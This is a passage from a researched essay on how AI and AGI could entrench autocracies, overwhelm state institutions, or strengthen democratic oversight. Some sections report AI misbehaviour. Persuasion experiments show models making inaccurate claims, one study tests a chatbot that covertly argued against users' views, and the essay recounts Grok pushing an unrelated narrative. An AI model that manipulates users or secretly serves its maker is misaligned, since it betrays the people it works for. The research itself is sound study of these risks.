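In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether a much narrower kind of AI already helps an autocracy prevent unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had awarded to firms making facial-recognition AI. This let them follow unrest and purchases in each prefecture, a level of government below the province.

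When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, local security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

It is harder to show that the AI then reduced unrest, because the places that buy the most AI tend to have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which the police do not control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether a prefecture sees unrest too. They compared how strongly prefectures with more and less facial recognition reacted to weather that favoured unrest. An extra standard deviation of security AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter.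 When agencies had also bought cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

The contracts also benefited the firms. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Such a contract tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other, contrary to the traditional view that autocracies stifle new technology.

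This is unusually direct evidence, but the estimate is imprecise. In the version with the most controls, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 2 to 54 per cent. Prefectures that bought more AI may also have differed in unmeasured ways, although this is less likely because AI bought by other public bodies had no effect. The unrest was local, so the study cannot show how the same tools would perform against a nationwide uprising. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI. But the systems they studied could only recognise faces. AGI could also read messages, work out who was organising a protest and plan how to stop it.

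More recent evidence covers more countries but is weaker on causes. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, use an index of digital repression that covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. The average score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Repression intensified in China, Russia and Myanmar, but scores also rose in countries where they had historically been low, such as the United States, Italy and Argentina. Feldstein and Joshi consider AI a big factor because it lets security forces search messages, bank records and drone footage quickly, and it has become cheap enough for poorer states to use. Their explanation is plausible, but the index also counts repression that doesn't require AI, such as internet shutdowns, so its rise does not by itself show how much AI contributed.

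The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, credits AI with identifying hundreds of suspects from terabytes of video. The committee also uses AI to look for people suspected of "extremist" activity. According to *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026), states are increasingly automating their efforts to silence critics abroad.

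Such tools do not guarantee that a government survives. Feldstein and Joshi describe how Hungarians exposed corruption through channels outside the state-controlled media, which helped unseat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters who organised through social media forced their leaders from office. But none of these governments had surveillance on China's scale, so these cases are weak evidence about what protesters could achieve against a government with AGI.

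### Could a regime become permanent?

A regime or set of values is entrenched when nobody, inside or outside, can change it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that to become entrenched, a totalitarian state would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this.

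Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself, perhaps for millions of years. To last that long, the regime would have to keep the same goals, use machines to enforce them without relying on people who might rebel, and face no outside power strong enough to overthrow it.

Preserving the goals looks easiest. People change their minds and die, but a computer can store a goal, or a whole AI system that pursues it, without loss. Suppose a regime keeps five copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and annually restores any that differ from the majority. The goal is lost only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. With eleven copies, the chance falls below 1 in 2 billion. This assumes that the copies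 fail independently, but a hacker or faulty update might corrupt all of them together.

Stored goals also need interpretation. The words of a constitution can stay the same for two centuries while judges change what they mean. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could solve this by storing copies of its AI too, then restarting an old one to ask whether a new policy fits the original aims. This would work only if the original AI had been aligned and the old copy could understand policies designed by far more capable successors. The ruler would also have to be willing to fix the regime's goals for ever. Few dictators would find that attractive while they are alive, because they would lose the freedom to change the goals themselves.

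Automated police and soldiers would replace the insiders who have removed most dictators. But machines can break down, and members of the ruling group can still quarrel over who controls them. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years. If AGI cut that risk by nine-tenths, to 0.2 per cent a year, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 350 years. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require an annual risk of about 0.07 per cent. It is therefore an extreme claim that a regime would last forever, though one that lasted 350 years would outlive everyone alive at its start.

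The lack of an outside rival is the hardest condition to meet. Military defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" in less than thirteen years. Caplan considers rivals so important that he sees movement towards world government as the great political danger. A regime's future leaders would have much less reason to lose faith in it if there were no freer countries to compare it with. To eliminate all its rivals, a regime would probably need either an agreement among most of the world's powers or the kind of lead that only a fast intelligence explosion within a single project could produce.

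A regime could still entrench itself in one country while the rest of the world stayed free. North Korea has survived for decades next to a far richer democracy, largely because a war to remove its rulers would be devastating. A nuclear-armed dictatorship with automated police might be just as safe from invasion and much safer from its own officials.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely entrenchment is. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand (quoted in Econlib, 2008). He acknowledged that this involved guesswork, and he made the estimate long before current AI. AGI would raise the probability if it helped with succession, which seems likely. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable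 for billions of years, but he admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of that stability is "pretty hand-wavy". The argument is considerably stronger for a single country over several generations, because that requires neither world domination nor perfect machines.

### When the state cannot keep up

Courts, agencies and police forces can keep up with their work partly because creating more work for them takes time or money. A lawsuit costs money, an objection to a new road takes an evening to write, and a fraudster can make only so many phone calls a day. Cheap AI agents could remove these limits.

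In 2017, before modern chatbots existed, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for the public's views on internet regulation and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million from a single college student using simple software. Officials could spot many of the fakes because the wording was repetitive. AGI could write every comment differently and invent a plausible person behind each one.

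Public bodies could use AI too, but some of their work might have to stay with people. Suppose a judge spends twenty hours on a typical case, fifteen reading and drafting and five in hearings that the law requires a human to conduct. If AI did all the reading and drafting, the court could handle four times as many cases. But if AI also made suing so easy that ten times as many people did it, the court would keep falling further behind. It could raise its fees, which would shut out the poor, or let AI decide cases, which would give AI even more of the government's work.

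Even good AI is of little use to an agency that cannot act on its results. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a tax department used a model to find fraudulent firms. The model flagged some firms that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process.

The police face a further problem, which Bullock and colleagues call a "legibility arms race". The word "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who pointed out that governments can regulate only what they can see and measure. AGI would help a tax inspector trace money through a hundred companies, but it would also help a criminal set up a hundred thousand of them under false identities. Electronic payments have already helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies have made it easier to launder money.

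A state can also fail because an armed group outfights it. In October 2019 Mexican forces captured Ovidio Guzmán, a drug lord's son, in the city of Culiacán. Hundreds of gunmen took over the streets, and the government released him the same day. A cartel with AGI might put up such resistance with cheap drones and far fewer men. But the Mexican state recovered, and its forces captured Guzmán again in 2023. A government can usually afford many more copies of an AI than a gang can, so it should win most prolonged contests if it adopts the technology in time. However, it has to protect every hospital and power station from an attacker who can choose to hit just one.

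Bullock and colleagues argue that institutions could be overwhelmed in these ways, but do not measure this. Rich states with plenty of computing power seem more likely to suffer slow courts and unanswered complaints than collapse. Collapse is a greater danger for states that already struggle to collect taxes or control their territory. A state could also lose legitimacy long before it collapsed, if people relied on private AI services to settle disputes and protect their property because the state no longer did.

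### Remedies that feed the other danger

People naturally respond to a failing state by strengthening it, which can push a country out of the corridor and into despotism. In March 2022 gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days, and the legislature declared a thirty-day state of emergency that suspended several constitutional rights. It has since renewed the emergency more than forty times, and the police have arrested over 80,000 people. Murders, which had already been falling, became rare. Voters re-elected President Nayib Bukele by a huge majority in 2024, although the constitution appeared to forbid a second consecutive term. In 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

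Fear of what small groups might do with AGI could justify much stronger measures. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* discusses the hypothesis that some future technology will be so destructive that only states with global reach and extensive surveillance powers could prevent its invention. On this view, even a small chance of catastrophe might outweigh the benefits of political liberty. Caplan warns that turning to world government to prevent such catastrophes could lead to lasting totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat.

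Measures against despotism can also weaken the state. Strong encryption protects both dissidents and extortionists. Cotra's proposal that companies sell their best AI to any buyer would make it available to criminals too, but licensing it only to a few trusted users would make it easier for a government to monopolise the technology. If people had to prove their identity before commenting on a proposed regulation, nobody could submit seven million comments under false names, but the government would know who had made each criticism.

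Better technology can reduce this conflict. Bullock and colleagues recommend "structured transparency", which lets people share one fact without revealing the rest of their data. A woman could prove that she is an adult resident who has not yet commented without giving her name. Bullock and colleagues would also allow the authorities to override these protections in narrowly defined circumstances, so the system's safety would depend on the people who could authorise this. A country might require the consent of both a court and the legislature. That would stop a president who controlled neither, but in 2021 Bukele's party used its majority in the legislature to replace the judges of El Salvador's constitutional court.

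## Could AI strengthen self-government?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a country stays free only while society keeps pace with the state. If they are right, citizens need to gain at least as much from AI as their rulers do. For citizens, AI could check officials' claims, predict the effects of policies, deal with public offices on behalf of people who lack time or money, and help millions of people deliberate together. Researchers have tested some of these uses, though only with systems well short of AGI.

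### Checking officials and predicting policies

Suppose a health minister says waiting times have fallen. A voter might need an hour to find the figures and compare them with what the minister promised two years ago, and few will bother. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, argues that an AI agent could do this almost immediately, which would give politicians more reason to avoid dubious claims.

Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false, but only about as much as people do with an ordinary internet search. AI's main advantage is therefore that it takes less effort, which matters only if people who never searched start using AI to look into these questions.

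Some checks on government work even if most citizens take no interest. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Rosie, a program that examines the expenses of members of parliament, such as restaurant receipts, and publishes suspicious claims. A few journalists and political opponents can then investigate them. AGI could extend this to every public contract, if the government publishes them.

Forecasts could help voters see what they disagree about. Suppose one party says that a rent cap would reduce the number of rental homes, and another denies it. If a forecaster with a good record predicted 8 per cent fewer rental homes within five years, voters could stop arguing about the size of the effect, but they would still have to decide whether lower rents were worth that loss. AI's good record on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to predicting the effects of policies. This is hard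 to check, because if parliament rejects the cap, nobody learns what it would have done.

### Agents for people who lack time or money

People already use chatbots to help them deal with public offices. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies political conversations with AI and finds that 89.5 per cent of requests are for help with seeking information, writing or processing documents. Much of this is paperwork for public programmes. Few people use AI to make their views public.

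AI agents that help with paperwork are most useful when people are failing to claim what the law already promises them, and less useful when two sides are competing. A woman who has been refused a disability benefit may not be able to afford a lawyer, but an agent could explain the decision, find the deadline and draft her appeal. In a dispute with her landlord, an agent would help her less, because the landlord will have one too, perhaps a better one. An agent could also find the landlord's other tenants and help them negotiate together, which would give them some of the power that a large company gets from its size.

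A more ambitious idea is to let agents take part in politics in their users' absence. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried this on a public website. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and then joins debates. It writes an opinion, can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposals. A voting rule picks the winner. The site emails users every week about something their agent has done, and they can correct the agent.

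By May the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.75 against 0.65, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions in the comparison came from interviews, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the AI's own view was replacing the user's.

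Mistakes of this kind can change a result even if they are rare. Suppose 45 per cent of citizens support a new airport, and agents report their users' views correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the agents will report 46 per cent support. If every mistake turns an opponent into a supporter, they will report 55 per cent, and the airport will win. *Generative AI voting*, which simulated voters in American presidential elections and a city's vote on local projects, concludes that fair voting rules make collective choices resilient to AI's biases. That may help when a city picks several projects from a long list, but no rule for counting votes can correct a yes-or-no decision when the agents' mistakes all favour the same side.

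In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue against using language models in formal democratic decisions. They say some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so a citizen loses something when a machine takes part in her place, even if it predicts her vote perfectly. When people's interests conflict, they also need a fair and transparent procedure. The losing side cannot check a model's prediction of what everybody wanted the way it can watch a count of ballots. Lazar and Manuali see a better use for AI in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

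### Deliberation with an AI mediator

The political scientist James Fishkin thinks democracies struggle to combine equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. A referendum counts everyone equally but does not require anyone to discuss the question. An open online forum can include everyone, but the most active users dominate it. Citizens' assemblies deliberate well, but they typically have only 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026).

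In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an early attempt to solve this problem with AI, the "Habermas Machine". Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a number of statements, perhaps 32, that the group might agree on. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election to choose the winning statements. The members criticise the winning statements, and the machine revises them. The process takes about fifteen minutes per question.

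The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's about 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

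A preference of 56 per cent is only a modest win over human mediators. The machine's main advantage is that it needs seconds instead of minutes and could in principle serve any number of groups at once. But *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it does not inform participants about the issue. A group that starts with a false belief may therefore agree on it. Critics also doubt that deliberation should aim at consensus, since people sometimes need to understand a disagreement rather than find words that hide it. Many people may also not want to take part. Sharoff cites a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it.

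Other researchers have used AI to prepare people for discussion or to coach them during it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to reword their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy, which is reassuring if the aim is to improve discussion without steering opinion.

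In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three.

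Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that only wrote. At 0.31, a randomly chosen chatbot group would score higher than a randomly chosen video group about 59 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement came from groups whose members disagreed, which is where a democracy most needs it. But the same AI model ran the reflective chats and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured ways of arguing that it had encouraged. Li and colleagues did check its scores against another model's and had people check a sample of 108 messages.

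None of these trials had close to a million people deliberating together. If a million citizens each wrote 100 words, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to read everything. Enríquez and colleagues think AI could prompt people to reflect, summarise what they write and moderate their discussions, at little extra cost per person. But they warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views, and almost nobody could check a summary of a million opinions against the originals. A practical safeguard would be to ask a random sample of contributors, with extra people from small minorities, whether the summary includes their view. Enríquez and colleagues also think AI should make information easier to get without speeding up deliberation, because people need time to change their minds.

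### AI that informs can also persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them, across 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, under typical conditions, moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect.

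Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most effective strategy was to give people many facts, or what looked like facts. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a recent version of GPT-4o to argue this way, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimate that an AI optimised in every way they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. People do not seem to be persuaded by the arguments because they contain falsehoods, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods are more likely a side effect of making so many claims.

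Similar methods work in election campaigns. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for a leading candidate before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports larger effects than television-style video advertisements usually have. The models made more inaccurate claims for one side than the other, so even models instructed to be truthful could mislead voters more in one direction, according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025).

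AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and asked them to sign real petitions, using their own names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised, so a party could use AI to mobilise its supporters without changing anyone's mind.

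All these experiments paid people to take part, and the participants had little reason to ignore the AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in three American states. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever there was an opening in the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

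The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that the shifts would have been 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, if the policy had been on a ballot. The secret campaign had few opportunities to persuade, and 40 per cent of its targets never encountered the subject. But participants who seemed likely to give it more opportunities were no more persuaded than the others. People also rated the chatbot used in the secret campaign as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

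This is the best evidence so far that companies cannot easily steer voters in secret, but it covers a single issue and a deliberately restrained chatbot. A small effect could also decide a close election. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2 percentage points. If half of a state's voters used the same chatbot and it moved them by one point, the result would shift by half a point, more than that margin. However, the one-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and people's choice of president is probably harder to change than their opinion of a basic income.

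Warnings offer some protection, as Orchinik and Rand found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). But suspicion also makes people less receptive to AI that corrects their mistakes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT challenge people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A politician caught lying by an AI fact-checker could exploit this by calling the fact-checker partisan. Citizens need to know which AI to trust, and they can't learn that from general warnings about AI.

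### Would these gains survive AGI?

AGI should be better than current AI at most of this work. It would make fewer mistakes in a benefits appeal, write fairer summaries and predict more accurately what a user thinks. Whether citizens would have more control over their government depends mostly on who obeys their decisions and who controls their AI agents.

Even excellent deliberation achieves little if the government can ignore it. In 2016 and 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and in 2018 voters did so in a binding referendum. In France, 150 citizens spent months drafting climate policies after President Macron promised to submit them "without filter". Many of the proposals were weakened or dropped, and in 2021 the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. The French government still had to face voters the next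 year. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work, taxes or obedience could consult millions of them through an excellent AI mediator and ignore their recommendations.

AI might also help citizens use what leverage they still have. Strikes and boycotts often fail because each person fears acting alone, and AI agents could find out privately how many others would join. Before AGI, this could make strikes much more effective. Afterwards, people would have little work to withhold, and a boycott would threaten companies only if they still depended on citizens' spending.

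A personal agent strengthens its user only if it works for that user. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed immediately, but they would find it much harder to notice an agent that fought every unfair bill except those from its maker's business partners. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could detect secret persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. For agents that act, auditors could also submit pairs of identical complaints about different companies and check whether the agent pursued both equally hard.

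Page expects agents to serve their users only if competition and transparency limit the companies' influence over the agents. Competition requires that people can switch agents, which may be difficult once an agent has ten years of memories about its user. A law could require companies to let users take those memories with them, and could give agents a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's. Poor people would also need agents about as capable as those of the companies they deal with. A democracy has the power to pass such rules while voters still have leverage, but citizens would depend on the same government to enforce them afterwards.

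It is unclear how persuasive AGI would be. Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments suggest that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion. A thousandfold increase would then add about 5 points, too little to control how people vote. But further training of models of the same size made a larger difference than a tenfold increase in computing power, and none of the experiments tested a superintelligence or an assistant that a person had trusted with every important decision for years. The field experiment found few opportunities for persuasion partly because people seldom discussed politics with the chatbot, and that protection would weaken if they relied on AI for most of what they read and heard.

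### A superintelligence for everyone

If personal agents can protect people, perhaps everybody should have a superintelligent one. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, explores this as a way to keep power from concentrating. Dickens cares most about individual liberty, and therefore prefers many people having their own AI to a democratic government controlling a single superintelligence. Under that government, the majority would decide what the superintelligence did and could force everyone else to comply.

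A company that built the first superintelligence would have little reason to hand out copies, so Dickens suggests distributing AI earlier and improving it in small steps. Everyone would first get an assistant that is capable but well short of superintelligence. Developers would then make an improvement small enough that the new AI could not defeat all the existing ones combined, give everyone the new version, and repeat the process. A developer that kept an improvement to itself would risk a conflict it could not win with the rest of the world.

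How small the steps must be depends on who owns the computers. Suppose that a company has a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and that strength in a conflict is capacity multiplied by the AI's effectiveness. The company could defeat everyone else if its new AI were more than three times as effective as the old one. If only half of the others joined forces against it, the threshold would fall to one and a half times. If people's assistants ran in the company's own data centres, it could simply switch them off.

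Wide access would also give superintelligence to people who want to do terrible things. If a billion people had a superintelligence, and one in ten million of them wanted to cause mass deaths, there would be 100 would-be attackers. If each made one attempt, and defences had an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of at least one successful attack would be 63 per cent. If defences had a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of a successful attack would fall to about 1 per cent. The defenders would have superintelligence too, but some weapons, such as an engineered virus, may be much easier to use than to defend against. Dickens doubts that the gradual plan helps with this problem, and adds that superintelligences with conflicting goals might fight wars or threaten one another with torture.

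Dickens gives the plan "maybe a 1–10% chance of working" and would rather pause AI development. Even if the plan worked, it would protect only those with their own AI, which would exclude animals and perhaps digital minds. It also would not provide collective self-government, because people with their own superintelligences would still have to agree on taxes, borders and which weapons to ban, and find a way to enforce the agreement on those who voted against it.

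The plan itself depends on such an authority. Dickens thinks it would need a binding international agreement to keep progress slow, monitoring of AI chips, and perhaps a way to shut down the data centres of any party that broke the rules. Whoever controlled the shutdowns could disable everybody's protection at once, so people would still need a way to hold them to account.

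## Who should decide whether AGI is built?

Dickens's plan is about who should get superintelligence once it exists. A few companies are already trying to build AGI, and no electorate has approved the attempt. Lazar and Pascal consider this undemocratic even if AGI turns out to be safe. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. AGI would reshape the economy, politics and culture, and so almost everyone's life.
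2. In a democracy, people whose lives a decision would reshape should share in making it, as equals.
3. At present, a few people at a few companies decide whether to pursue AGI.
4. Their pursuit of it is therefore undemocratic.

Suppose a developer demolished a town centre without asking anyone and built a better one. The residents could enjoy the new centre and still object that the decision was theirs to make.

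Regulation does not answer this objection. Safety rules can require fire doors in a new stadium even if the town was never asked whether it wanted one. Lazar and Pascal say that public debate has likewise focused on "guardrails" for AI, and that a democracy should also decide whether to allow AGI to be built. They do not think a company's directors can make that decision for the public, even with good intentions. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), another version of the essay, they warn that without a public decision, people may "sleepwalk into an AGI future" they do not want.

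Step 2 needs a limit, because a novelist doesn't need permission from millions of people to change how they think. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests that the case for deciding something democratically is stronger when a decision's effects fall on third parties, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the trouble. People can choose not to read a novel, but a person who never used AGI could still lose her job to it, along with her leverage over the government.

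### Free enterprise and free research

AI companies risk their investors' money to make products that customers choose to buy. Some economists argue that companies benefit society most when they simply pursue profit. Scientists, with good reason, do not ask voters which questions they may study. Stalin's government suppressed genetics on political grounds, and Soviet biology suffered for decades. If a majority could forbid AGI, it might forbid other research it disliked or did not understand.

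*Democratic AI is Possible* accepts that people should mostly choose for themselves how to use AI. But customers choose only for themselves, and profit is a good guide to the public interest only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually takes government action. Studying a technology is also different from building it. Physicists can publish papers on nuclear fission without the licence a company needs to run a reactor. A law could similarly require permission only for the largest training runs, which would not affect nearly all AI researchers.

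That line may not last. If the computing power needed for AGI halved every year, a system that required 100,000 chips today would require about 100 in ten years. A law would then have to cover much smaller projects, which would make the worry about free research more serious.

### Technologies nobody voted on

Nobody voted on the printing press, the car or the internet. Democracies let people invent things and deal with the consequences later, as they did when they introduced speed limits and driving tests for cars. A vote in 1900 on whether to allow cars would have required voters to foresee suburbs and motorways. If it was acceptable to introduce cars without a vote, it is hard to see why AGI should need one.

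Lazar and Pascal reply that societies can stop a technology, and give human cloning as an example. Cloning is a weak precedent because no army or large industry wanted cloned people. Nuclear power is a closer precedent. Austria had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and the station never opened. Democracies can also decide to allow a technology. British law prohibited fertility treatment that combines DNA from three people until 2015, when the House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to legalise it.

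A better reply is that democracies could regulate cars after they were introduced because cars left citizens with their jobs and their power to strike. AGI might take away both, and a public that waited to see the consequences might be unable to respond. This reply is only as strong as the argument that democracy depends on citizens' leverage, but even a moderate chance that the argument is right is a reason to decide before AGI is built.

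Choosing when to vote on AGI is harder than choosing when to vote on a power station, because companies improve their models a little at a time and nobody agrees on a test for AGI. A law could instead use something measurable as a trigger. Lovely asks whether any public would vote to let AI improve itself, which suggests one possible trigger. A legislature could require companies to get its approval before AI led more than a certain share of their AI research. By Anthropic's own figures, this share has already risen steeply there, so the legislature would have to set the trigger low and check the measurements itself.

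### Rival states

If one democracy refuses to build AGI, other countries may carry on, and the refusal might only ensure that an authoritarian government gets AGI first. Amodei gives this as one reason for building AI at all. In the United States, companies also use it to argue against regulation.

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, reply in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the race is less hopeless than it looks. They compare it to a stag hunt rather than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, all the hunters must cooperate to catch a stag. Each would prefer a share of the stag to a hare, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off will settle for the hare.

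Suppose two governments each assign a value of 10 to slowing down together, 7 to racing while the other slows down, 4 to racing together, and 0 to slowing down alone. A government that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from slowing down and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from racing. It should slow down if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent, so inspections that raised its confidence above that level would be enough to change its choice. But if racing alone were worth 12, each government would race even if it were certain the other would slow down, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

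Which game governments are playing depends on how much they value a lead. A government has little to gain from building superintelligence first if it expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control, but it may value a lead above anything else if it expects to control its own. Landemore and Tang's account is therefore more convincing if alignment is hard and governments know it.

Even in a stag hunt, each side needs evidence that the other is keeping its word. Landemore and Tang note that evaluators who are hired by AI companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds could not reassure a rival government. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a witness that all sides could trust. Such an assembly might make a slowdown look less like an American or Chinese trick, but governments would still have to let inspectors into their data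 centres.

The danger from rivals is a reason for citizens to vote to build AGI, but it does not show that companies should make the decision. Citizens can weigh that danger as they weigh foreign threats when they vote on defence spending.

### Which people?

If everyone affected by AGI should have a say, American voters have little more right than American companies to decide alone, since Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) complains that the rest of the world is absent from the meetings where these decisions are made, and that governments of the Global South can only watch.

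A vote cannot settle who should vote on AGI, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A principle that includes everybody a decision might affect would let nearly all of humanity vote on AGI and on many less important matters. It would also seem to include people not yet born, who cannot vote.

A global body would have its own difficulties. If organisers chose 1,000 people by lot from the whole world, about 350 would come from India and China and about 40 from the United States. Members from dictatorships might be afraid to say what they thought. The United States and China would be unlikely to obey the result. Rost mentions researchers who go further and argue that it is wrong to build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. If that meant everyone's consent, one person could block superintelligence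 forever, even for patients who might die without a cure it could find.

A few company boards are too small a group to decide whether AGI is built, even if it is unclear exactly who should have a say. A country can ban AGI on its own territory without claiming to decide for anyone else, as Austria did with nuclear power. Allowing AGI is harder to justify, because a national majority that votes yes exposes people abroad to risks they have not accepted. A reasonable compromise would require a domestic vote before anyone builds AGI in a country, and an agreement with other countries on cross-border risks. Many affected people would still have only indirect influence, through their governments, and people in dictatorships would have hardly any.

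### Input and control

Companies often respond to such arguments by consulting the public. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish it from control, because whoever runs the consultation chooses the subject and decides what to do with the answers. *Democratic AI is Possible* turns this distinction into a scale, the Democracy Levels, based on how much power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process.

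| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone | A company writes its own rules on AI persuasion |
| 1 | Gives advice that the organisation may ignore | Anthropic's collective constitution; Meta's Community Forums on AI |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | Anthropic's exercise, if the company had fixed such a procedure |
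| 3 | Produces a binding decision | The same exercise, if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result |
| 4 | Starts automatically in specified circumstances, and its decision is binding | Meta's Oversight Board, when it rules on individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | A system with its own checks and balances (hypothetical) |

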